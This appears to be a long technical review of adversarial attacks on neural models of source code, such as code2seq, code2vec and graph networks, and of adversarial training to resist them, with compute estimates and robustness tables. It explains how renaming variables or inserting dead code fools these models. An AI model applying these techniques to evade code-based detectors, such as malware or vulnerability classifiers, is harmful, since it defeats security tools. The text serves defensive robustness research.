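
Four programmers rated the naturalness of 100 altered C functions from each method. ALERT's names scored close to 4 out of 5, and unrestricted MHM's about 2. Natural names make the attacks more plausible but also shrink the perturbation set, and the maximum loss over a smaller set can't be higher than over the full one. Training on ALERT's output therefore targets the worst natural renaming, which may be much less damaging than the worst renaming of any kind. Yang and colleagues do not report how often unrestricted MHM succeeds against these models.

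They also say that gradient attacks on one-hot vectors do not apply to CodeBERT, because it splits names into several tokens. This seems too strong, since the token-sequence model of Ramakrishnan and colleagues also splits names, and their gradient step fills each hole with one such token. Splitting makes it harder to search for longer names but does not prevent the attack.

### Picking names without running the network

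The method that needs the least computation does not use the network's predictions. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021) noticed that the length of a token's embedding vector in code2seq varies with how often the token appears in the training data. Rare tokens have short vectors, common tokens have longer ones, and the most common tokens have short ones again. Code2seq represents a name as the sum of the embeddings of its parts, so a name whose parts have long vectors can dominate the input.

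STRATA picks a random local variable and replaces its name with one token repeated five times, so the name's embedding vector is five times as long as the token's. It draws the token either from those with the longest embedding vectors, which requires access to the embedding table, or from the most frequent ones, which requires only token counts from the training data. On Java methods with at least one local variable, choosing by embedding length lowered code2seq's F1 from 36.9 to 21.4, and choosing by frequency lowered it to 23.1. Repeating a token drawn from the whole vocabulary lowered it to 31.0.

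Springer and colleagues report that STRATA outperforms all the gradient attacks of Ramakrishnan and colleagues except the one that picks the worst of the eight transformations. On the full test set, STRATA left code2seq with 74% of its original F1 when it used embedding length and 77% when it used frequency. Gradient-based renaming left 94%, print statements with gradient-chosen text left 75%, and the worst transformation left 59%. STRATA was therefore slightly more damaging than the print statements when it used embedding length, and slightly less damaging when it used frequency.

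STRATA's large advantage over gradient-based renaming comes mostly from its longer names. The gradient attack fills a hole with a single token. When STRATA also used a single token against the same kind of model, F1 barely moved from 36.9, reaching 36.2 with tokens chosen for their long embeddings and 37.2 with frequent tokens. The results show that code2seq has a serious weakness to five-part names, which an adversary limited to single tokens does not cover. They leave open whether counting words is a better search than following gradients over the same set of names.

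### Access and coverage

The methods differ in what they need to know about the network and in which rewrites they can search.

| Method | Access | Rewrites it can search |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP (Yefet and colleagues) | Gradients from the network or a similar one | Renaming a variable, adding an unused one |
| Sketches with gradient filling (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | Gradients | Any listed transformation, with gradients choosing only the tokens in holes |
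| Random sampling (Bielik and Vechev) | Outputs | Any rewrite that keeps the label |
| Joint choice of sites and tokens (Srikant and colleagues) | Gradients | Replacing tokens and inserting statements with a free token |
| MHM (Zhang and colleagues) | Output probabilities | Renaming variables and functions |
| ALERT (Yang and colleagues) | Output probabilities and a pre-trained model that suggests names | Renaming local variables to natural names |
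| STRATA (Springer and colleagues) | Embedding lengths or training-set word counts | Renaming one local variable |

These attacks can't be ranked by their success rates, which were measured in different ways. DAMP's 94% is for a single renaming against a network that chooses among about 200,000 method names, where many wrong answers are easy to reach. MHM's 92% is for any number of renamings against a network with 104 classes, and the joint attack's 52% counts individual words in predicted names. Only comparisons within the same experiment are very informative about the search itself, and in those, gradients usually beat random choice by a wide margin.

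Access to the network's weights matters a great deal to an outside attacker but hardly at all in training, because the developer already has them. A search method for training should mainly be judged by how high a loss it finds for a given amount of computation, and by whether it covers the rewrites the model will be given later. Gradient-based search finds high-loss changes to names and strings with relatively little computation. Every method here that handles structural changes, such as unrolling a loop, searches for them by enumeration or random sampling.

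## How is the search fitted into training, and what does it cost in compute?

An attacker searches once, against a finished network, but adversarial training has to keep searching because every update to the weights can change which rewrite gives the highest loss. Suppose renaming a variable gives a program a loss of 1.6 and adding a print statement gives it 0.9. Training on the renamed version may lower its loss to 0.5, which would make the print statement the worse rewrite. For images, the usual solution is to attack each batch just before the network trains on it.

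Searching for code rewrites during training is slow because external program-analysis tools must convert each candidate from the network's input format to a syntax tree and back.

Bielik and Vechev measured how long program edits take in their work on type prediction. Renaming a variable or changing a constant leaves a program's structure alone, so their code can directly edit the arrays of numbers that the network reads. Doing this once for the whole training set took 0.1 seconds. Structural changes, such as adding dead code, took 7 seconds because the code has to turn the arrays back into programs, edit them and convert them again. They explore 20 modifications per sample in each epoch (one pass through the training data), so editing takes 2 seconds per epoch if all the changes are renamings and 140 seconds if all are structural. Over 20 epochs, this adds up to 40 seconds or 47 minutes,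 not counting the time to run the network. A single TITAN RTX graphics card was enough partly because their training set had only 1,000 programs.

### Generating the sketches in advance

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 150,000 methods per dataset and took the external tools out of the training loop altogether. Before training starts, they apply the transformations to every program and store the resulting program sketches, with the holes still open. During training, they only have to fill the holes, using the gradient step described earlier. If *Sₓ* is the set of stored sketches for program *x*, and *z[r]* is sketch *z* with the token *r* in its hole, the objective becomes

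$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in S_x,\; r} L(w,z[r],y)\Big]$$

This works because a sketch doesn't depend on the network's weights, whereas the most damaging token does.

The drawback is that the random choices made in building a sketch, such as which variable to rename, never change. In a method with six local variables, the stored sketch renames the same one in every epoch, with a new name each time. The network is never trained on that method with any of the other five renamed, although it is trained on renamings of other kinds of variables elsewhere.

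Storage also limits how long the sequences can be. With eight transformations there are 8ᵏ sketches per program, so 150,000 programs need 1.2 million sketches for *k* = 1 and 4.9 billion for *k* = 5. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained only with *k* = 1, which leaves out rewrites that do damage only in combination. Unrolling a `while` loop, for example, has no effect on their token-sequence model by itself, but they found that it strengthens other transformations. They relied on training against single transformations to protect against longer sequences, and tested this with five-step attacks.

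### Choosing one transformation for a whole batch

The objective requires the worst transformation of each program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead pick the single transformation that gives the highest loss over a whole batch, apply it to every program in the batch, and train on the results.

| Transformation | Program A | Program B | Program C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
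| Insert a print statement | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Worst for each program | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.23 |

The print statement has the higher average, so the network trains on it for all three programs. Program B's real weakness is renaming, but in this step it contributes a loss of only 0.3. In general,

$$\max_t \sum_i L_i(t) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_t L_i(t)$$

where *Lᵢ(t)* is the loss of program *i* under transformation *t*. The two sides are equal only if one transformation is the worst for every program in the batch.

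Choosing one transformation per batch may weaken the attack more than any of the other shortcuts, because in the attacks on code2seq, different programs seemed vulnerable to different transformations. Larger batches make the problem worse, since differences between programs average out and the search tends to pick whichever transformation does the most damage overall. Training should partly correct this, because once the network can handle added print statements, for example, the loss they cause falls and the search picks another transformation.

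It is less clear how much computation the shortcut saves. With or without it, the network has to process all eight versions of each program to compare their losses. The shortcut seems to save mostly data handling, since the network can train on a ready-made batch instead of a new one assembled from eight sources.

### Attacking once per epoch

The tokens in the holes also go out of date as the model trains. Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose new tokens after every epoch for the token-sequence model, which trains for 10 epochs, and after every two epochs for code2seq, which trains for 20. Both schedules require about ten attack passes, each of which fills the holes in all the stored sketches.

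For the token-sequence model, attacking the whole dataset once per epoch takes as many attacks as attacking each batch just before training on it, because each program comes up once per epoch. The benefit is that the attack can run as a separate job. For code2seq, the dataset is attacked every two epochs, which halves the number of attacks. In both cases, the network's weights keep changing after the tokens are chosen. By the last batch before a new attack, the tokens are nearly one epoch old for the token-sequence model and nearly two for code2seq, so a name that was very damaging when it was chosen may be harmless.

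In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) tuned the interval between attacks, from one batch to ten epochs, and found that it affects accuracy as well as the compute required.

Finally, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used less data because the full experiments would have taken too much time and storage. They randomly sampled 150,000 methods from each of their four training sets, which originally had between 408,200 and 693,700. They report that this had minimal effect on performance. Every training approach they compared used the same reduced data, so the comparison is fair, but more ordinary training data might have narrowed the gap between the approaches.

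### Estimating the training time

Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't say how long training took, but they do give timings for attacking code2seq on a test set, with ten transformed versions of each of 20,000 programs (200,000 in all). The right-hand column of the table scales these timings up to the 1.2 million sketches used in training. This estimate assumes the same hardware and a running time proportional to the number of sketches.

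| Step | Measured, 200,000 versions | Estimated, 1.2 million sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the sketches | 10 minutes | 1 hour, once |
| Fill the holes using gradients | 120 minutes | 12 hours per pass |
| Run the network on the results and score it | 60 minutes | 6 hours per pass |

Ten attack passes would therefore take about 120 hours, or five days. Generating the sketches takes only an hour, so the attack passes are a larger bottleneck than the one removed by moving the tools out of the loop. Without the cut to 150,000 programs, the largest dataset would need about 55 hours per pass and 555 hours for ten. Even with the cut, training against all sequences of five transformations would multiply the work by 4,096, and a single pass would take 5.6 years.

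The estimate could be off in either direction. The timed sketches had five transformations each, while the training sketches have one, so generating them should be faster. The time to fill the holes should depend less on the number of transformations, because one gradient computation covers all the holes in a sketch. Some sketches may also be redundant, since a method without a `while` loop has nothing to unroll. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the token-sequence model as "somewhat faster, but still very slow", so its ten passes would take less than 120 hours.

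They also don't specify how many graphics cards (GPUs) each timing refers to. They used GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and Tesla V100 cards, and say that sampling only ten sequences kept the total evaluation under 24 hours on four V100s. If that total covers all 32 models in the study, at about three hours each, the timings must be for one card. The 120-hour job would then take about 30 hours if spread evenly over four cards.

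### Compared with normal training and augmentation

There is no published time for normal training on the same data, so the simplest comparison is to count how often the network processes a program. One gradient computation is a forward run on a program followed by a backward run. The backward run takes about twice as much work as the forward run, so a forward run alone takes roughly a third of the work of a gradient computation. The table gives estimates for code2seq, in millions of gradient computations over 20 epochs.

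| Training method | Updating the weights | Filling holes | Picking the worst of eight | Total | Relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Augmentation with one random rewrite | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst of eight, random tokens | 6 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Worst of eight, gradient-chosen tokens | 6 | 12 | 8 | 26 | 8.7 |

Normal training processes 150,000 programs 20 times, or 3 million in total. Augmentation doubles this by adding a randomly transformed copy of each program. Adversarial training also uses two versions, because its loss combines the original program with the attacked one. The ten attack passes add 12 million. Comparing eight versions of every program in every epoch takes 24 million forward runs, which use about as much compute as 8 million gradient computations.

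By this count, adversarial training takes almost nine times as much computation as normal training and more than four times as much as augmentation. For the token-sequence model, the ratio to normal training is about 13, because it trains for half as many epochs with the same number of attack passes. The third row shows an intermediate method that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used as a baseline. It picks the worst transformation but fills the holes at random, and takes about half as much computation as the full method.

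The ratio for code is probably higher than these counts suggest, because the one-hot vectors that the attack needs take up far more memory than token indices. A batch of 32 programs with 200 tokens each is 6,400 indices in normal training. With a vocabulary of 15,000, the same batch in one-hot form is 96 million numbers, or nearly 400 megabytes at four bytes each, and the gradient takes up the same amount again.

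Counting gradient computations gives only a rough estimate of training time, as measurements on an image classifier show. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), an epoch of normal training took 19.25 seconds on an RTX 4090D, and an epoch with a 20-step attack took 123.85 seconds. The second took 6.4 times as long, while the count of gradient computations would predict about 21 times. *Ignition Phase* also shortens training by 8% to 25% by training normally for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs before starting the attacks. This should carry over to code models, since attacking a network that has barely begun to learn is unlikely to help much.

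### Costs of other methods

Published training times for other code models are hard to find, although most papers name their hardware. Srikant and colleagues give no training time for their attack, which chooses the places to edit as well as the tokens. For training, they recommend one to three iterations of two steps each. Smoothing averages over ten copies, so a program could take up to 20 gradient computations with one iteration and 60 with three. Filling the eight sketches used by Ramakrishnan and colleagues takes eight gradient computations. Srikant and colleagues' stronger attack is therefore likely to be several times slower, although it doesn't need a separate sketch for each transformation.

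Jia and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs on four 16 GB V100 GPUs, but they don't report how long this took. Their method also attacks every batch during pre-training, which uses about 500,000 Python or 600,000 Java methods, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the compute.

Bielik and Vechev give timings for editing programs but not for training as a whole. Their full method trains several models one after another, each making predictions for part of the data. They note that training ten models takes ten times as long as training one, and their most accurate versions used seven or eight. Removing irrelevant parts of the input adds little time, because the solver that decides what to remove takes less than a second.

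Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, call the sketch method "too complicated to be practical". They avoid rewriting programs during training by altering the embeddings of names directly. Their attack takes three gradient steps per batch and reuses the gradients to update the weights, so training should take about three times as much compute as normal. It needs about 20 GB of memory and fits on one RTX 3090 or V100. They don't give training times either, and they ran each experiment only once because of limited computing resources.

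More recent timings are available for general language models, where the search also changes vectors inside the network and needs no program-analysis tools. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports times for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using eight search steps per update and H200 GPUs. An existing method took 0.65 seconds for a batch of eight texts. A version designed to use less computation took 0.44 seconds and cut peak memory from 25 GB to 11 GB. At these rates, one epoch over 150,000 inputs would take about 3.4 hours or 2.3 hours on a single GPU. Both are much less than the estimated 12 hours for one attack pass on code2seq, a far smaller network, but the H200 is also much faster than the cards available in 2020.

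### Attacking only once

Developers can reduce compute the most by not repeating the search during training. In adversarial fine-tuning, they train a model normally, attack it once, and then train it further on a mixture of original and attacked programs. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) describes this as the common strategy for code models. To limit compute, its method attacks only a random 10% of the training set, then fine-tunes on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial programs. Attacking every program in the training set on each of ten passes would take a hundred times as many attacks. However, the attacked programs are the worst cases for the model as it was before fine-tuning, and they are not updated as the model changes.

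The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes an experiment comparing five ways of organizing adversarial training, using code2seq and a network that identifies a program's author. The results suggest that developers can make models more robust by training them longer. Pre-trained models needed less training time than models without pre-training and stopped improving after a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Another survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), describes adding adversarial examples to the training data as the main emerging defence for large code models, and calls for scalable, provably correct transformation tools.

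These tools are slower for some languages and rewrites than for others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues generated about 330 sketches per second. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, applied several rules at several places to produce 26,947 variants of 178 vulnerable code samples in 341 seconds, or about 80 per second. At *NatGVD*'s speed, generating 1.2 million variants would take a little over four hours. This is manageable if done once before training, but repeating it for each of ten attack passes would add 42 hours.

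## How much does it help code2seq, code2vec and token-sequence models?

The main evidence comes from 32 models that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained to predict method names. They used two networks, code2seq and a token-sequence model they call seq2seq, and four datasets. Two of the datasets are the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions that GitHub released in 2019. The other two are java-small, the smallest of three Java collections published with code2seq, and a dataset drawn from py150, which contains about 150,000 Python programs.

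They trained each network on each dataset in four ways: normally, with augmentation, with random filling, and with gradient filling. Random filling uses the worst of the eight transformations, with random tokens in the holes. Gradient filling, the full method, uses the gradient to choose the tokens.

The test attack also uses gradient filling. It tries all eight transformations on each test program and keeps the most damaging one. Training applies one transformation to a whole batch, so the models face a somewhat stronger adversary in the test than in training. The table shows their F1 under this attack on the CodeSearchNet Java methods.

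| Model | Normal training | Random filling | Gradient filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-sequence model | 17.2 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| code2seq | 19.6 | 23.5 | 27.5 |

The full method raises F1 under attack by 15.6 points for the token-sequence model and 7.9 points for code2seq, slightly more than the averages of about 14 and 6 points over the four datasets. Under attack, code2seq does a little better than the token-sequence model when neither is adversarially trained, but clearly worse when both are.

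The attack still lowers F1 after adversarial training. The token-sequence model trained with gradient filling scores 37.8 on unmodified CodeSearchNet Java methods and 5 points (13%) lower under attack.

### How much of the gain comes from the search

Training on rewritten programs might make a model more robust even if no algorithm picks the worst ones. For the token-sequence model, random filling gives 12.9 of the 15.6 points, and choosing tokens with the gradient adds only 2.7. For code2seq, random filling gives 3.9 of the 7.9 points, and the gradient adds another 4.0.

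By the estimates in the previous section, gradient filling takes about 2.7 times as much computation as random filling for the token-sequence model, and 1.9 times as much for code2seq. A developer short of computing time could reasonably settle for random filling with a token-sequence model, but with code2seq, random filling would give up half the benefit.

Random filling still involves a search, because it compares eight transformations and trains on the worst. Augmentation involves no search and barely helps code2seq. Nearly all of code2seq's gain therefore depends on searching for damaging rewrites, with about half from the choice of transformation and half from the choice of token. In the 2022 version of the study, which lists Henkel as first author, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that adversarial training beat augmentation in every evaluation they performed.

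The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* includes a comparison of five training methods, in which the key to robustness was also training on adversarial programs rather than merely perturbed ones.

The token-sequence model probably gains so much from random tokens because three of the most damaging transformations insert new code. Once a network learns to ignore the text inside a print statement or an `if (false)` block, the adversary's choice of token there no longer matters. Random tokens can teach this as well as carefully chosen ones, provided the network sees enough of them. Renaming is different because a real variable's name often helps predict the method's name, so a network that ignored all variable names would lose useful information.

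### Longer sequences of edits

Models trained against single transformations also resist longer sequences of transformations. Under the five-step attack on CodeSearchNet Java, the token-sequence model has an F1 of 9.8 after normal training and 29.7 after adversarial training with gradient filling. Going from one step to five lowers F1 by 7.4 points for the normally trained model and by 3.1 for the adversarially trained model, which never saw two transformations in the same program during training.

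The five-step attack tries only ten random sequences per program, so a more thorough search would lower both scores. It is still a meaningful test. Each sequence draws five times from the eight transformations, so the chance that a given transformation appears in at least one of the ten sequences is

$$1-(7/8)^{50} \approx 99.9\%$$

The attack therefore almost always includes the transformation that would do the most damage alone, usually combined with several others. The small additional loss suggests that a model that can handle each kind of edit has little extra trouble with combinations. This applies only to combinations of the eight transformations used in training, and we can infer little from it about kinds of edits the model has never seen.

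### New sources and other languages

A method-naming tool may never face an attacker, so it matters whether adversarial training also helps with ordinary code that differs from the training data. In the 2022 version of the study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that robust models did better on unseen data from different sources, but were not clearly better when transferred from one programming language to another.

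Both results make sense given the transformations. Code from another source is likely to use different variable names, logging habits and error handling, and the adversary varies all of these during training. Moving from Java to Python also changes the keywords, syntax and standard library, which none of the eight transformations imitates. The improvement on new sources is a better argument for using the method in an editor than any score under attack, because it is useful even when no programmer is trying to fool the model.

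### code2vec against single edits

Yefet and colleagues tested code2vec against their own gradient attack, DAMP, which renames one variable or adds one unused declaration. Their adversarial training uses two losses for each program, one on the original and one on a version attacked with a single search step. It took about three times as long as normal training. The test attack was stronger, with up to two steps.

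They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model for one extra pass through the training data using only attacked programs. Two other defences serve as comparisons. One hides all variable names from the model during training and testing. The other leaves the model unchanged and hides a variable name in its input if the name's embedding is unusually far from the average embedding of the other names and constants in the method.

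The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that remain correct when the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer. The last column is F1 without an attack, measured only on programs that the original model named correctly, so the original model scores 100.

| Defence | Renaming | Unused variable | F1 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 22.8% | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 68.8% | 99.3% | 95.0 |
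| Adversarial fine-tuning | 13.6% | 31.1% | 85.1 |
| Training without variable names | 100% | 100% | 90.4 |
| Filtering out unusual names | 74.4% | 96.7% | 97.9 |

Adversarial training cuts the success rate of the renaming attack from 94% to 31%, and that of the unused-variable attack to nearly zero. The difference may be because the unused declaration always goes at the end of the method and carries no information about what the method does, so the model can learn to ignore it with little downside.

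Adversarial training also makes it much harder to push a model into predicting one particular wrong name. Yefet and colleagues tried ten target names. Between 10% and 83% of predictions survived renaming before adversarial training, depending on the target, and between 78% and 99% survived afterwards. Survival rose from 10.4% to 98.9% for the target `mergeFrom`, but only from 82.8% to 85.1% for `clear`.

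The model trained without variable names is hard to beat because renaming can't change its predictions and it still reaches an F1 of 90.4. The adversarially trained model scores 95.0 without an attack, but if 31% of its correct answers fail under renaming, its score drops to roughly 65. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the adversarially trained model is the better choice only when attackers rename variables in fewer than about 15% of programs. For a malware classifier, which may face attackers most of the time, hiding the names could be simpler and safer, although it would not protect against changes to a program's structure.

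The filter also does slightly better than adversarial training against renaming, and it needs no retraining. But Yefet and colleagues assume the attacker can see the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could restrict the search to names that pass it. Reducing the vocabulary, so that the model treats rare names as unknown, did not help. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, only 6.6% of predictions survived renaming.

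Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly. When the attacker added an unused variable to get the prediction `run`, survival fell from 77.6% to 56.6%. One pass may have been too short, and training only on attacked programs may have made the model worse on ordinary ones. *Security of Language Models for Code* reports a better result for starting from a trained model. In that experiment, pre-trained models could become more robust than models trained on a combined loss, the kind Yefet and colleagues used in their more successful method.

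### code2seq against long names

The most complete recovery is for code2seq against STRATA, an attack that renames a local variable using tokens with long embedding vectors. Springer and colleagues took a code2seq model trained on java-small and fine-tuned it for one final epoch. For each method in the training set, they generated 15 renamed versions: five with a single token, five with a combination of five tokens, and five with one token repeated five times. They then tested the model on methods with at least one local variable.

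| Test programs | F1 before fine-tuning | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| Renamed to one token | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Renamed to five tokens | 26.3 | 37.0 |
| Renamed to one token repeated five times | 21.4 | 36.6 |

The score under the strongest attack rises to 99% of the original model's score on unmodified code. Springer and colleagues say the fine-tuning took no more computation than standard training. However, with 15 versions of each method, the single epoch could contain as many programs as 15 ordinary epochs.

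The STRATA test is easier than the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues used. STRATA generates both the training and test programs by drawing a token at random from a list of 1,000, without checking how the model responds. Fine-tuning on its output is therefore closer to augmentation with a well-chosen list of names than to worst-case training. The result shows that code2seq can learn to handle implausibly long names when trained on enough of them, but an attacker who searched for the worst of these names might still find some that work.

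Springer and colleagues also tested a code2seq model trained against the gradient attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They compared it with a normally trained model under two attacks, gradient-based token replacement and STRATA.

| Training | F1, unmodified | F1, gradient attack | F1, STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Against the gradient attack | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

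Adversarial training raises F1 by 9.9 points under the gradient attack but by only 2.8 points under STRATA. The gradient attack uses only single-token names, so the model was never trained on five-part names like STRATA's. This fairly small extension of the perturbation set removed most of the protection.

### Training against a stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues asked whether a better search for attacks during training produces a more robust model. They trained a token-sequence model on Python in three ways: normally, against the baseline that edits a random site, and against their own attack with smoothing. They tested each model against three attacks, all limited to one site. The table gives the percentage of correctly predicted words that each attack turned into errors, so lower is better.

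| Training | Baseline attack | Optimized sites | Optimized sites with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Against the baseline attack | 18.0% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| Against optimized sites with smoothing | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.8% |

Training against the stronger attack gives the best result in every column, including against the weaker baseline. This supports the usual argument that training against a strong adversary also protects against weaker ones, even when the search for the worst case is approximate.

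Training against the baseline attack reduces the success rate of the strongest attack by 11 percentage points but, oddly, that of the baseline itself by less than two. The model seems to have learned mostly to resist the extra damage that smoothing can do. Because the baseline is a simplified version of the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the experiment doesn't show how much training with the new attack would improve on training with the full version.

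*Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, presented at a programming-languages conference in 2023, also combines a new attack with adversarial training. It reports that its training method gave every model tested the largest gain in robustness, against both existing attacks and the new one.

### Retraining with a few thousand attacked programs

Zhang and colleagues used far fewer adversarial programs. They added 2,000, generated with their renaming attack MHM, to a training set of 38,924 C and C++ programs. They then trained their two classifiers, the LSTM and ASTNN, from scratch on the enlarged set and attacked the new models with MHM again.

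Adversarial training reduced MHM's success rate from 71.3% to 46.4% for the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% for ASTNN. Accuracy on unmodified programs rose from 92.9% to 94.0% for the LSTM and fell from 98.2% to 98.1% for ASTNN. Multiplying this accuracy by the share of attacks that fail gives an estimate of robust accuracy, which rises from 27% to 50% for the LSTM and from 8% to 44% for ASTNN. These are large improvements for a 5% increase in training data, but MHM still succeeds against both models about half the time.

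Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network relying less on misleading clues. Names such as `sushu` ("prime number") correlate strongly with the problem a program solves, so a classifier can do well by relying on them. The adversarial programs break this correlation, which pushes the network towards features that renaming doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 to 3,000 adversarial programs and chose 2,000 as a compromise, because using more tended to make the models more robust but eventually lowered their accuracy.

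They did not train a comparison model on 2,000 randomly renamed programs. Random renaming would also weaken the link between `sushu` and prime numbers, so some of the improvement might not require an attack. The same may be true of the code2vec and STRATA results. The experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues are more informative here because they include both augmentation and random filling.

### Why code2seq gains less

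Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq is harder to make robust because one edit to a program can alter many of the paths that the network receives. For example, suppose a method's syntax tree has 30 leaves, and one variable accounts for four of them. Renaming the variable changes 13% of the leaves. If every pair of leaves defines a path, 110 of the 435 paths include the variable, so the renaming changes 25% of the paths. In a random sample of 200 paths, about 50 would change.

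Inserted code has a similar effect, since each new leaf can form a path with every existing one. Adding four leaves to the same tree creates 126 paths, 22% of the new total of 561.

If this were the main problem, code2seq should also be more fragile than the token-sequence model before adversarial training. Attacks on normally trained models give mixed evidence. Print statements with gradient-chosen text hurt code2seq more, which fits the conjecture. But dead code, which also creates many new paths, did less than half as much damage to code2seq as to the token-sequence model, and try/catch blocks and renamed fields also hurt code2seq less.

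The code2vec results are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the conjecture, since code2vec uses the same kind of paths and adversarial training raised its survival rate under renaming from 6% to 69%. But the comparison is loose because Yefet and colleagues allowed only one kind of edit at a time and used a dataset with more than 16 million methods, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on 150,000 per dataset.

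code2seq may not even depend very much on its paths. As Srikant and colleagues point out, the original code2seq experiments found that a version trained only on tokens performed about as well as one trained on tokens and paths. In principle, then, adversarial training could teach the network to rely less on paths when they become unreliable.

Code2seq may also have gained less because it received new adversarial tokens only half as often per epoch as the token-sequence model. This explanation is more plausible because the choice of token accounts for half of code2seq's improvement on CodeSearchNet Java but only a sixth of the token-sequence model's. Training both networks on the same schedule, and adding a version of code2seq without paths, would separate the effects of the schedule and the paths.

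## How much does it help graph neural networks?

In the most detailed experiment on graph networks, adversarial training alone made them only slightly more robust. Bielik and Vechev trained five networks, three of them graph networks, to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. Each network assigns one of nine labels to every variable, constant and expression in a file: four basic types (string, number, boolean and void), functions that return each of these, and "other". An expression such as `x + y` requires three predictions, one for each variable and one for the sum.

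The three graph networks work on the syntax tree, with extra edges that link uses of the same variable and connect return statements to their functions. GCN, a graph convolutional network, is the simplest. GGNN, a gated graph neural network, has a learned gate that controls how much of its old vector a node keeps in each round. GNT is a transformer adapted to graphs, and it learns how many rounds to run for each node. For comparison, an LSTM reads the nodes of the tree as a sequence. DeepTyper, an earlier type-prediction network, has two LSTM layers with a layer between them that connects all variables of the same name.

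The test makes 1,000 attempts to break each prediction by renaming things in the program, and 300 more that also change the program's structure. A single wrong answer counts as a failure. For a network that always answers, robustness in this sense is the same as robust accuracy. The table gives the median and standard deviation of three training runs with different random seeds.

| Network | Accuracy, normal training | Robustness, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
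|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 44.9 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 0.4 | 51.9 ± 1.3 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 87.1 ± 0.3 | 55.1 ± 2.6 |
| GCN | 82.6 ± 0.6 | 49.1 ± 1.1 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 49.3 ± 3.1 |
| GNT | 89.3 ± 0.9 | 47.4 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 0.4 | 50.0 ± 0.5 |
| GGNN | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 86.1 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 1.5 |

Some of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. GCN's gain of 0.2 points is far smaller than the variation between runs, and DeepTyper's 2.7 points are about as large as the combined spread of its two robustness figures. GNT's 2.6-point gain is probably real, because its runs varied less. Only the LSTM and GGNN clearly improved, by 7.0 and 5.8 points. The standard deviations are rough estimates, because each comes from three runs.

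Even where adversarial training clearly helps, most of the accuracy loss remains. The attack lowers GGNN's accuracy by 34.6 points after normal training and by 28.2 points after adversarial training. The token-sequence model of Ramakrishnan and colleagues lost only 5 points of F1 to a single-step attack after adversarial training, although the task and the attack were different.

### Why an edit anywhere can matter

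Bielik and Vechev attribute the weak results to how much of the program each prediction depends on. Their networks process whole files of up to 3,000 tokens. In a graph network, each round of messages carries information one edge further, so after several rounds an edit can affect the vectors of distant nodes.

An attacker is more likely to succeed when a prediction depends on more places in a file. Suppose, for illustration, that a prediction depends on 200 places, and each independently has a 1% chance of allowing an edit that causes an error. The chance that at least one such edit exists is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With only 20 places, it would be 18%.

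The results in the table only partly support this explanation. All five networks can draw on distant parts of a file, so the explanation doesn't account for why the LSTM gained 7.0 points and GCN almost nothing. It also implies that GNT should have an advantage, because half its nodes stop after three rounds or fewer, but after normal training GNT was the least robust of the three graph networks. A more direct test is to cut the dependencies and see whether robustness improves.

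### Removing edges from the graph

Information travels between nodes only along edges, so removing edges limits which edits can reach a prediction. Bielik and Vechev call their method for this representation refinement. It looks for the smallest set of edges that keeps the loss about the same:

$$\min_{\alpha}\sum_{(x,y)}|\alpha(x)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(x,y)} L(w,\alpha(x),y)\;\approx\;\sum_{(x,y)} L(w,x,y)$$

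Here α(x) is the graph of program *x* after the removal, and |α(x)| is the number of edges left.

The method removes edges by kind, which is defined by the edge's own type and the syntactic types of the two nodes it connects, such as an identifier and a function call. When it removes a kind, it removes every edge of that kind from every program. Whether an edge is kept therefore depends only on the edge and its two nodes. If it depended on the whole program, an attacker could add or remove the edge by editing code far away. The rule also doesn't use names, so renaming a variable can't bring an edge back.

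The method scores each node by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding and summing the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It then scales the scores so that they sum to 1 for each prediction, and treats nodes that score above a threshold as relevant.

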